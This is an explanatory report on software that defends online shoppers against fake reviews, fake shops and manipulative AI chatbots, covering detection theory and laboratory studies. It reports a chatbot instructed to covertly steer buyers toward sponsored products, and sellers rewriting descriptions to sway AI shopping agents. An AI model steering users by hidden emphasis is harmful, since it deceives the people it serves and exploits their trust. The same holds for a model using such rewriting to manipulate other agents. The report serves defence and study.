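# User-Side AI Agents as a Defence Against Manipulative AI-Generated Commerce

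## What a user-side defender is and what it faces

A user-side defender is software that works for an online shopper to detect, warn of or avoid manipulation. Examples range from browser extensions that grade product reviews to AI agents that search, compare and pay on the shopper's behalf. Marketplaces and review sites run their own detection systems, called platform filters, which use account and payment data that shoppers can't see. Interest in user-side defenders has grown because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make fake reviews, fake shops and persuasive sales talk much cheaper to produce.

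A shopper searches a large marketplace for wireless headphones at about $80 and gets several hundred models, in an order they did not choose. Sellers have paid for some of the top places, and a small "Sponsored" tag may be the only sign of this. This is called steering, which means presenting options so that the buyer chooses what suits the seller or the platform.

One pair of headphones has 4.7 stars from 2,300 ratings. Some of the reviews may come from people who never held the product. A fake review is one that does not reflect a real experience of the product and aims to mislead, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Five-star reviews from people who received the headphones and got their money back for posting are a borderline case. Amazon bans reviews written for money, according to *Behind the scenes*, the company's account of how it polices reviews.

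The shopper can't decide between two models and asks the store's chatbot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can influence such a choice. Across two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote those titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias. Because the sponsored titles were chosen at random, the increase can't be explained by those books suiting readers better. People may be more careful with an $80 purchase than with an e-book.

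Then a social media advert offers the same headphones for $39 at a shop the buyer has never heard of. The shop copied its photographs from the manufacturer's website and made up its glowing reviews. A fake shop like this takes the buyer's card details and sends a counterfeit or nothing.

The shopper goes back to the marketplace, where the $80 price rises to $97 on the last screen, with $6 added for "service" and $11 for a protection plan with a pre-ticked box. Designers call this a dark pattern, an interface or conversational tactic that exploits habits or biases to get users to act against their interests.

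### Written by AI, false, manipulative

A text can be AI-generated, false or manipulative without being either of the other two. A buyer who likes a pair of headphones but writes poor English may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest review, which is then AI-generated but still true and harmless. Another buyer may misremember the battery life and write "40 hours" instead of 30, which is false but not meant to mislead anyone. A human salesperson can write a manipulative description without using AI or saying anything false, by leaving out that a cheaper pair does the same job.

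The distinction matters in practice because a detector of AI writing can only indicate whether AI wrote a text. A tool that hid every AI-generated review would hide an honest one from a buyer who used AI because their English is poor, and would let through a fake that someone typed by hand. Fact-checking can miss manipulation too, since the protection plan with the pre-ticked box involves no false statement and a chatbot can steer a buyer by emphasis alone.

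### What AI changes for attackers

A seller who wanted 200 fake reviews used to need people to write them, and people who write that many start to repeat themselves. A language model can write 200 different reviews in minutes for very little money, as easily in German or Japanese as in English. The old advice to look for clumsy grammar and copied phrases is therefore much less useful.

Personalisation may matter more than volume. An advert makes the same pitch to everybody, but a chatbot can sell the same pair of headphones by mentioning noise cancelling to a shopper who has just said they commute by train and sweat resistance to one who runs marathons. Salvi and colleagues also point out that people can scroll past or block a sponsored result, whereas in a conversation the same model answers the question, selects the products and chooses the words.

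AI helps much less with the other requirements of fraud. A convincing fake review on a large marketplace also needs an account with a plausible history, often a recorded purchase, and a device that has not already been used for fifty other accounts. These are visible mainly to the platform, which is one reason the division of information between platform and shopper matters so much.

### Four kinds of defender

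The same technology helps the shopper. Hardly anyone reads 2,300 reviews, and even fewer people read the terms of a protection plan. Software can read both in seconds, as thoroughly on the twentieth purchase of the day as on the first.

A review grader takes the reviews on a product page, with their dates, star ratings and whatever the site displays about each reviewer, and returns either a letter grade or a star rating recalculated without the suspect reviews. Fakespot, a browser extension, was the best-known example. The result is an opinion about the evidence, and the shopper decides what to do with it. Because a review grader only assesses reviews, it does not help the shopper deal with the chatbot or the checkout.

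Scam warnings are cruder and act earlier. Software in a browser, phone or messaging app checks a web address against lists of known fraudulent sites, or runs a model over the page or message, and interrupts the shopper before they enter a card number. This is the defence that matters for the $39 headphones. It has to be fast and nearly always right, because people learn to click past warnings that keep appearing on legitimate sites.

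A monitor runs throughout a page visit or conversation. It could point out that a countdown timer restarts whenever the page reloads, that a box was already ticked, or that the chatbot has returned to the same pair of headphones four times after the shopper asked about others. It needs access to the whole session, including what the shopper types, so the shopper has to trust it with much more information than a review grader would need.

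The shopping agent goes further by acting for the user. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, distinguishes generative AI, which responds to queries, from agentic AI, which can assess a goal, plan the steps and carry them out. According to the law firm Ashurst, one of those regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority, gives the example of a personal agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases for a consumer.

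*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock store to study how AI agents choose products. The agent opens a results page showing eight products in two rows of four, takes a screenshot and passes it to an AI model with instructions to examine every product, explain its reasoning and select one. The selected product then goes into the basket. In another version, the model receives a ranked list of product data instead of a screenshot.

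An agent like this can compare products without fatigue, but it has weaknesses of its own, which sellers can exploit instead of the shopper's. The three models in the main experiments (all from 2025, and since superseded) penalised products with a "Sponsored" tag. But a product's position on the page still changed its chances considerably, and telling the model to ignore position made little difference. When the researchers had a second AI rewrite one product's description using data on competitors' sales, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping.

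A shopping agent is a defender only so far as it protects the aims of the person using it. *Building Consumer Agency*, an essay from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, distinguishes "agents that work for you, and agents that work on you". Retailers' own assistants show why this distinction matters. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. People who use Sparky may have been bigger spenders to begin with, so the figure does not prove that the assistant caused the difference. Higher spending is still good news for a retailer, whereas a defender would be judged on how much money it saved its users or how many purchases they returned.

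### How many people use AI to shop

Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who has used AI for one shopping task may not plan to use it for holiday shopping.

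Sales data fit that picture. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services grew 91% over the previous year's Cyber Monday. The growth starts from a small base. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic. Purchases by agents are rarer still. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much.

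Agents' current performance seems to justify caution. Wahba describes a test that autumn in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask.

### What the platform sees and what the shopper sees

A marketplace filters reviews using records that outsiders do not have. Amazon says it uses links between accounts, sign-in activity, each reviewer's history, risky patterns of behaviour and customers' reports of abuse. Platforms commonly hold payment and device records too. Amazon's tools include graph neural networks, which learn from a map of who is connected to whom. Forty accounts that all review the same twelve products can stand out as a group on this map even when each review looks ordinary. Before awarding a "Verified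 Purchase" badge, Amazon checks that the reviewer bought the item in its store at a price available to most shoppers. Its investigators may also inspect goods in the warehouse for slips of paper that offer rewards for reviews.

The shopper's software can see the text, images, prices, dates and public profiles on a page, but not whether two reviewers share a bank card. Amazon argues that people outside the company cannot always tell a fake review from an authentic one. Its example is a product that collects reviews quickly because its seller has paid for advertising or offers a good product at a good price. An outside grader could easily mistake that burst of reviews for fraud. Amazon has an interest in discouraging others from second-guessing its filter, but outsiders do lack data that the company holds.

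The shopper's side has some information that the platform lacks. With permission, a defender can learn from the buyer's history that they returned their last over-ear pair because it pressed on their glasses. It can also check whether another store sells the same headphones for $12 less, or look up the $39 shop's web address and find that it was registered nine days ago.

Even a shopper who trusts the marketplace's filter has reasons to want a second check. The filter does nothing about false shops elsewhere. Much of the trade in fake reviews also happens outside the store, for instance in social media groups, and TechRadar's *Amazon says even its AI can't stop fake reviews* reports that Amazon concedes such misconduct is harder to detect and stop when the company acts alone. The platform also steers shoppers itself, and a marketplace that sells the top places on its search page has no reason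 to build a filter against them, however many fake reviews it removes. Consumer law addresses some of these problems, but a fine usually comes long after the purchase. In Britain, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes, that law applies to the conduct of AI agents just as it does to that of people.

### How to score a detector

All of these tools sometimes miss manipulation and sometimes flag honest content, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show how often each mistake happens. Suppose a grader checks 100 reviews of the headphones, 20 of which are fake.

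| | Grader flags it | Grader lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fake review (20) | 16 caught | 4 missed |
| Honest review (80) | 8 false positives | 72 rightly passed |

Recall is the share of fake reviews that the grader catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. A false positive is an honest review that the grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest reviews flagged, here 8 out of 80, or 10%.

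A third of this grader's flags land on honest reviews, although its false positive rate is 10%. That rate is the share of honest reviews it flags. People often confuse it with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and so assume that nine flags in ten are right. Each wrong flag can lose an honest seller a sale or put the buyer off a good pair of headphones.

The base rate is the share of all items that are manipulative, 20% in this example. It depends on the market, not the tool, and when it falls, so does precision. If only one review in a hundred on a page were fake, the same grader, with the same recall and false positive rate, would be wrong about most of the reviews it flagged.

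## Theory: what limits any detector of fakes

### Precision when fakes are rare

A formula shows how far precision falls as fakes become rarer. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The fakes that a grader catches make up a share pr of all reviews, and the honest reviews that it wrongly flags make up a share (1 − p)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

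precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 10% of 1,000 reviews are fake, a grader with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 90 of the 100 fakes but also flags 90 of the 900 honest reviews, so its precision is 50%. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would reduce the number of honest reviews flagged to 9 and raise precision to about 91%. Raising recall to 100% while keeping the false positive rate at 10% would raise precision to only about 53%.

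On a test collection that is half fake and half honest, the original grader would have 90% precision. Developers who test on such collections can therefore report a precision that no shopper will get in practice. Shoppers can't easily correct for this, because nobody outside the marketplace has a good estimate of the base rate of fakes on a given page.

A monitor that runs throughout a shopping trip has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, on a trip where nothing is wrong. The chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the shopper has a 64% chance of at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.26% per check. Real checks on the same page tend to go wrong together, so the true figure is somewhat lower than 64%.

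### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold that their makers choose. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more honest items. The best choice depends on how much harm each error does. Let A be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed fake, and q the probability that an item is fake. Flagging the item does (1 − q)A harm on average and letting it pass does qM, so flagging is worthwhile when q is greater than A / (A + M).

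For the unknown shop selling headphones at $39, a missed fraud costs the shopper at least $39. If a false alarm only makes the shopper lose a $3 saving over the next cheapest honest shop, the tool should warn once the probability of fraud passes 3/42, or about 7%. The threshold for hiding a single review should be higher, because one fake among 2,300 ratings hardly changes anyone's decision. If wrongly hiding an honest review does nine times as much harm as missing a fake, the threshold should be 90%.

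*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied a rule of this kind to email spam. The filter gained 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 point for each spam message it let through. With a penalty of 10 points for blocking a legitimate email, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam are better than 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the odds have to be better than 500 to 1. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 increased missed spam messages from 94 to 165 and reduced blocked legitimate emails from two to one.

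The best threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A false alarm can cost an honest seller a sale, but a tool built only for the shopper ignores that loss, so its threshold would be too low for the seller. A marketplace earns commission on both honest and dishonest sales, so its best threshold may be too high for the shopper. The shopper and the marketplace can therefore disagree about whether to flag the same review without either making a mistake.

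### A ceiling on telling AI text from human text

No threshold helps much if the two kinds of text are nearly alike. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every possible detector, however much computing power it uses.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

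Total variation distance (TV) measures how different AI text and human text are. Any yes-or-no property, such as "contains the word 'delighted' and is under 50 words long", holds for some fraction of AI texts and some fraction of human texts. TV is the largest gap between the two fractions across all such properties. It is 0 if AI and human texts have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions never overlap.

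The bound on AUROC follows in two steps. A detector's flag is itself a yes-or-no property, so its recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. On the graph, the best imaginable curve therefore starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area missing above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which gives:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

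With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. The TV also limits recall at any chosen false positive rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI-generated reviews is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 21 of every 100 AI-generated reviews. In a set of 1,000 reviews that includes 100 AI-generated ones, it would also flag 9 of the 900 human ones.

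The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as language models improve, but their evidence is thin. They measured it exactly only for small networks trained on artificial three-symbol sequences. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the patterns of groups in web pages and in the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The output of larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to the web pages. But merging words into groups can hide differences, so a falling estimate doesn't prove that the true distance fell. A very capable chatbot can still have a recognisable style. The argument is stronger when a seller trains or instructs a model to imitate real customers.

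### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reject the pessimistic conclusion. Their main example is a social media account that might be a bot. A detector can use many of the account's posts instead of just one, and small differences from human writing add up.

Suppose the best test for a single text flags 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, which corresponds to a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. Flagging an account when the test flags more than half of 25 independent texts from it catches about 85% of AI accounts and wrongly flags about 15% of human ones. With 101 texts, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection is possible with enough samples whenever TV is above zero. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so if a model halves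 TV, detection requires four times as many texts.

This result helps platforms more than shoppers, because a marketplace can gather everything an account and its linked accounts have posted, while a browser extension can access a public profile at most. Sellers can respond by using each account only once, but they then need many more accounts.

Pooling all the reviews on a product page is a poor substitute, because the page mixes several sources. If a tenth of the reviews are AI-generated and TV is 0.2, a random review from the page differs from one on an all-human page by a TV of only 0.02. By the 1/TV² rule, the detector would need a hundred times as many reviews as it would from a single source. Even then, it could show only that the page contains AI text, not which reviews are AI-generated.

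### Authorship and honesty

Both papers are about who wrote a text, not whether a review is honest. But Sadasivan and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also limits attempts to separate honest reviews from fake ones. The distance between honest and fake reviews is separate from the distance between human and AI text. It can be small even without AI, since a person paid to praise a pair of headphones may write much as a satisfied customer does.

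A detector can also use evidence beyond the wording of a review. Adding the account's age, purchases and payment records can increase the distance between honest and fake reviews, but never reduce it. The best possible filter with access to the platform's data can therefore outperform the best possible tool that reads only the text of a page.

### When the sender adapts

The bounds so far treat honest and fake reviews as fixed populations, but people change their fakes once a detector starts catching them. Dalvi and colleagues were early in treating this as a game, and they listed online shopping as one area where it occurs. In 2004, merchants were already altering their websites to stop price comparison programs from reading them.

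In their model, every change to a message has a cost, so the spammer alters a message only when the gain from getting it through exceeds that cost. The experiments used a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. Each message that got through was worth 20 units to the spammer, who could add innocent-looking words at one unit each, add them at a cost per character, or swap words for synonyms at one unit each. The table gives the number of spam messages missed, out of 481, when the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 10.

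| Spammer's tactic | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter became useless once spammers could add 20 words. For each message, the improved filter looked for spam that someone could have altered to produce it without too much effort, and counted any it found towards the probability that the message was spam. This recovered nearly all the lost performance when spammers added words, but much less when they used synonyms.

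The recovery depended on the generous assumptions that the filter had the spammer's exact costs and method, and that the spammer took the filter to be an ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns in the word-adding game, the contest never settled. Spammers added the most innocent words until the filter stopped classing them as innocent, then dropped them, after which the filter classed them as innocent again. The filter's score alternated between two values, but in every round it outperformed a filter that ignored the spammer's response.

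*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies how to classify cases when everyone can read the rule. In its game, the Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and the Contestant then changes a case's features if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort required. The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which would lead parents to fill their attics with unread books.

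For many kinds of cost, a detector does best by demanding more than an honest case would seem to need. Suppose that honest reviewers' accounts score above 5 on some measure of good standing, fraudsters' accounts score 5 or less, each extra point costs one unit, and getting a review accepted is worth two units. If the threshold is 5, a fraudster whose account scores 4 will raise the score to pass. If the threshold is 7, no fraudster gains by doing so, but an honest reviewer with a score of 5.5 must spend 1.5 units to get a review accepted. In this model, keeping out fraud imposes a cost on honest newcomers even when the detector makes no errors.

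Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the results. This problem is especially serious for user-side defenders, because a fraudster can install the same browser extension as everyone else and rewrite a fake review until it passes. Platforms can slow this trial and error by hiding their rules and delaying their decisions.

Finding the best rule can also be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that for some cost structures, no efficient algorithm can get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that even a locally optimal rule can be hard to find. These are worst-case results. When costs have a simple structure, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm efficiently gets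 close to the best rule.

### Cheap signals and costly signals

Both models imply that a detector should rely on features that are costly to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating local places. They set the cost of changing a review's word count at 0.1 and the cost of gaining followers at 1. Removing a web address or phone number also cost 1, because an advertisement without contact details loses its purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, the researchers chose the costs by hand and did not test how real spammers would respond.

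On a marketplace, wording is the cheapest signal to fake. A verified purchase costs more to fake, but less than you might expect from the product's price. Suppose a seller refunds a reviewer who buys $80 headphones. The seller gets the $80 back as revenue, minus the marketplace's $12 commission. If the headphones cost $28 to make and ship, the verified-purchase badge costs the seller $40 plus whatever the reviewer charges. For a $10 phone case, the badge might cost only a few dollars.

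An account with years of ordinary purchases is harder to produce because it takes time as well as money. But a fraudster can use the same account to post many fake reviews, unless the platform notices the pattern and closes it. A good signal is one that honest people produce without extra effort or expense. Someone who buys headphones for their own use gets a purchase record automatically. Someone who received them as a gift has no such record, so a filter that trusted only verified purchases would lose their honest review.

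### When fake reviews inform buyers

Fake reviews don't always leave buyers knowing less. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, modelled firms that pay to post anonymous praise of their own products. In the model, the effect on what buyers know depends on whether better firms do this more than worse ones.

Suppose one firm's headphones deserve 4 stars and another's deserve 3. If the better firm adds 0.6 stars with fake reviews and the worse firm adds 0.2, the ratings become 4.6 and 3.2. The gap grows from 1 star to 1.4, so buyers can tell the products apart more easily despite the random variation in honest reviews. If instead the better firm adds 0.1 and the worse firm 0.8, the ratings become 4.1 and 3.8, and the random variation can easily hide the 0.3-star gap.

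Economists disagree about whether better or worse firms manipulate reviews more. The answer depends on which firms gain more from an extra fake review. Better firms might gain more, for example because satisfied customers come back, or worse firms might, perhaps because good firms already have excellent honest reviews. In the model in *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006), firms spend more on promoting their inferior products.

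Firms can also be trapped into spending on fakes that fool nobody. If buyers expect every seller to inflate its rating by half a star, they subtract half a star from every rating, so an honest seller appears half a star worse than it is. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race" and finds that when honest opinions are precise enough, all firms and society would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste. As the volume of honest reviews grows, firms gain more from such filters than consumers do.

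*Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews* (Yasui and Yoshimoto, 2025) extends this approach to competing firms. Each product's rating is the sum of its true quality, the firm's fakes and random noise. Fakes raise both the price a firm can charge and the quantity it sells, so they are worth most to firms whose products are already good. When buyers are rational, they discount ratings correctly, so prices and sales are on average the same as they would be without fakes, and buyers end up slightly better informed. Naive buyers, who take ratings at face value, buy too much of the overrated products and lose heavily. Stronger competition reduces the number of fakes when buyers are rational but can increase it when they are naive.

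A user-side defender could therefore help without identifying individual fakes, by subtracting the expected inflation from each rating and so giving a naive buyer the judgement of a rational one. To do that accurately, it would need a good estimate of how much sellers of each kind of product inflate their ratings. In the model, when honest reviews become more precise, rational buyers rely on ratings more, and firms respond by producing more fakes. Raising the cost of each fake reduces their number. Yasui and Yoshimoto therefore treat tougher enforcement and more accurate honest reviews as two different policies.

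### What "keeping pace" means

Some fakes will always get past a detector, so a defence should be judged by whether manipulation loses money even after sellers have adapted to the defence, and whether honest buyers and sellers can tolerate its false alarms. The second condition is necessary because a tool that flagged every review would also make faking unprofitable.

Suppose a fake review earns its seller $15 in extra profit if it survives and nothing if the platform removes it in time. If each fake costs $1 to produce, the platform has to catch more than 93% of them to make them unprofitable. If ignoring reviews without a verified purchase raises that cost to $12, catching just over 20% is enough. Penalties also lower the share the platform has to catch. If a fake costs $1 and the seller loses $30 for each one caught, through a penalty such as a fine or a suspended listing, the platform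 needs to catch about 31%. Cheaper writing barely changes these thresholds when accounts and purchases make up most of the cost.

A user-side defender can rarely fine anyone or delete a review, and it affects only sales to its own users. If 5% of shoppers use a tool that neutralises 90% of fakes, a fake worth $15 to a seller loses about 68 cents of that value and remains very profitable. The tool may still protect those shoppers well, partly because sellers have little reason to adapt to it. That advantage would shrink as the tool became popular, so good results with a few thousand users are weak evidence of how it would perform with millions.

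## Laboratory tests of fake review detection

To measure a detector's recall and false positive rate, researchers need reviews they already know to be fake or genuine. These are hard to get because people who write fake reviews rarely admit it, and readers can't reliably identify them. Researchers have therefore used substitutes, such as copied reviews, reviews they paid people to write, and reviews a website had hidden as suspicious. The choice of substitute can change a detector's score more than the choice of detection method.

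### Copied reviews

In *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, Jindal and Liu (2008) studied 5.8 million reviews they had downloaded from Amazon in 2006. Some of what they counted as spam was easy to find, such as adverts, questions and comments about a brand instead of the product. They labelled 470 examples by hand and trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its AUROC was 0.987, close to perfect separation.

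Untruthful opinions were much harder to detect. Jindal and Liu read many reviews but couldn't reliably identify the untruthful ones, so they labelled duplicate reviews as untruthful instead. They treated two reviews as duplicates if at least 90% of the word pairs in the two texts were the same. This produced 55,319 suspicious reviews, most of which were duplicates that the same account had posted under several products. They left out duplicates posted by the same account on the same product, because the customer might have clicked submit twice.

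They then trained a model on reviews of manufactured goods such as electronics, treating 4,488 duplicates as fake and about 218,500 other reviews as honest. The model used 36 features of the review (such as its length), the reviewer (such as their average rating) and the product (such as its price). Its AUROC was 0.78. With only the text features, such as the share of positive words and of capital letters, the AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

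Both sets of labels contain mistakes. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) points out that a duplicated review is not necessarily deceptive. Someone who buys two similar pairs of headphones may paste the same honest opinion under both. The reviews labelled honest also included fakes that had no duplicates, as Jindal and Liu's earlier poster, *Review Spam Detection* (2007), acknowledges. When a detector correctly flags one of these fakes, the test counts it as a false positive.

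A more serious problem is that a seller with a language model doesn't need to copy reviews. Jindal and Liu tried to show that their model could also find fakes that weren't copies. They ranked uncopied reviews by the model's spam score and checked where the ranking placed reviews by people who had rated several products of one brand, each more than a star below the product's average. The top tenth of the ranking contained 44% of these reviews, compared with the 10% expected by chance. However, one of the model's features was a review's distance from the average rating, so this was not an independent check.

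Unusually positive reviews appeared near the top of the model's spam ranking less often than chance would predict. Jindal and Liu concluded that such reviews are rarely spam, but the model may have been unable to recognise promotional fakes, the kind a headphone seller would buy.

### Reviews written to order

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, solved part of the problem by commissioning fake reviews. They paid 400 people $1 each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write a positive review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They asked each writer to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic fake. For comparison, they took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels, with a similar range of lengths, from the travel site TripAdvisor. They excluded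 reviews by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake.

Three students judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and got 62%, 57% and 53% right. Only the student who scored 62% did significantly better than guessing. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake.

The best classifier was right 89.8% of the time on hotels it had not seen in training. It was a support vector machine, which weights each feature to find the boundary that best separates fake reviews from genuine ones. The features were single words, pairs of neighbouring words and 80 psychological categories such as emotion or family. Words and word pairs alone gave 89.6%, so the categories added almost nothing. A simpler classifier that used only the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was right 73% of the time.

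The words with the largest weights suggest why this worked. Genuine guests wrote about the bathroom, floor and location, while the paid writers, who had probably never seen the hotel, wrote about husbands, holidays and business trips and used "I" more. Ott and colleagues link this difference to research in which liars struggled to invent spatial detail.

The classifier still flagged 10.2% of the genuine reviews as fake. On a site where one review in ten is fake, about half of its flags would be wrong.

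The researchers in this experiment knew for certain that the fakes were fake, but the writers were all amateurs praising hotels in one city for a dollar. The result shows that software can recognise people who invent a hotel stay for a small fee, but not that it would recognise an experienced fraudster, or a reviewer who received the product free and knows it well.

### Reviews that Yelp had filtered

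Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tested the same text methods on suspected fakes from Yelp, a commercial site that publishes reviews of local businesses. Yelp moves suspicious reviews to a separate list that the public can read. The researchers collected about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants and treated as fake the 14% that Yelp had filtered.

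Mukherjee and colleagues first repeated the earlier experiment on Ott and colleagues' data and got 88.8% accuracy, so their version of the method worked. On positive Yelp reviews of popular hotels, the same method reached at most 67.6%. Word frequencies in fake and genuine reviews differed about twice as much in Ott and colleagues' data, where the fake reviews were commissioned, as in the Yelp data. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the paid writers knew little about the hotels and had no reason to try hard, while people who fake reviews for a living, or for their own business, know more and have a reason to make the reviews convincing.

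Training on the commissioned fakes and testing on Yelp reviews gave only 53% to 55% accuracy, even for the same 20 hotels. A developer who relied on the 90% score would have released a tool that performed little better than chance.

Reviewers' behaviour was far more informative than the wording of their reviews. The researchers used five measures of behaviour: the most reviews a person had posted in one day, the share that were positive, their average length, how much the person's ratings differed from other people's, and how similar the person's reviews were to each other. Three quarters of reviewers with filtered reviews had posted six or more in one day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day.

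The table shows the results for restaurants. The accuracy and recall figures come from tests on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. The false positive rates were calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column applies the same rates to the actual mix of reviews, of which Yelp had filtered 14%.

| Features | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the actual mix |
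|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 68% | 79% | 44% | 23% |
| Reviewer behaviour | 83% | 88% | 19% | 43% |
| Both | 86% | 87% | 17% | 47% |

Even the best version would be wrong about more than half of the reviews it flagged. Still, a user-side tool such as a browser extension could compute all five measures from dates, star ratings and review texts, as long as the site shows visitors a reviewer's other reviews. It could therefore consider more than the wording of one review at a time. Yelp can also use internet addresses, locations and mouse movements, which outsiders can't see.

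The labels in this experiment are Yelp's decisions, and Yelp keeps its method secret. The 86% therefore measures agreement with Yelp's filter, which may be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the filter relies on behaviour. If so, a detector that uses behaviour partly copies the filter, and the poor score for wording may partly mean that the filter gives little weight to wording. The researchers argue that the labels are mostly sound because people whose reviews were filtered behaved abnormally. But a filter that selects for unusual behaviour would produce that pattern even if many of the people it caught were honest, such as a tourist who reviews six restaurants on the flight home.

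A better test would use real-life reviews known to be fake, but most studies don't have any, as Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso note in *Fake Opinion Detection*.

### The first machine-written fakes

Researchers who generate fake reviews with a language model know exactly which texts the model wrote. Their tests then measure whether a detector can tell that a person wrote a review, rather than whether the review is honest.

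For *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, an early kind of language model, on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews of restaurants. Training took about three days on one graphics card, and the network wrote reviews one character at a time. A second program replaced food words with ones from reviews of the target restaurant, so that a review of an Italian restaurant would not mention sushi. In forum posts the researchers sampled, human writers charged an average of almost $20 per Yelp review.

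The researchers could adjust the "temperature", a setting that controls how often the network picks less likely characters. At low temperatures the reviews were repetitive, with both the service and the food "always great". At high temperatures they were livelier but contained more mistakes.

Yao and colleagues trained a support vector machine on reviews that Yelp had filtered, using 77 linguistic features, and tested it on a mix in which 12% of the reviews were machine-written. For reviews generated at the highest temperature, its recall was 58% and its precision 18%, so it wrongly flagged about 35% of the real reviews. A plagiarism checker set to let 95% of real reviews through also let through 96% of the machine-written ones, so the network that wrote them was not simply copying.

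Human readers rarely caught the fakes either. In almost 600 surveys, each with 20 reviews of one restaurant, readers flagged only 16% of the fakes generated at the most convincing temperature, and only 41% of the reviews they flagged were fake. In a second round, readers gave the fakes they had missed an average usefulness score of 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for real reviews.

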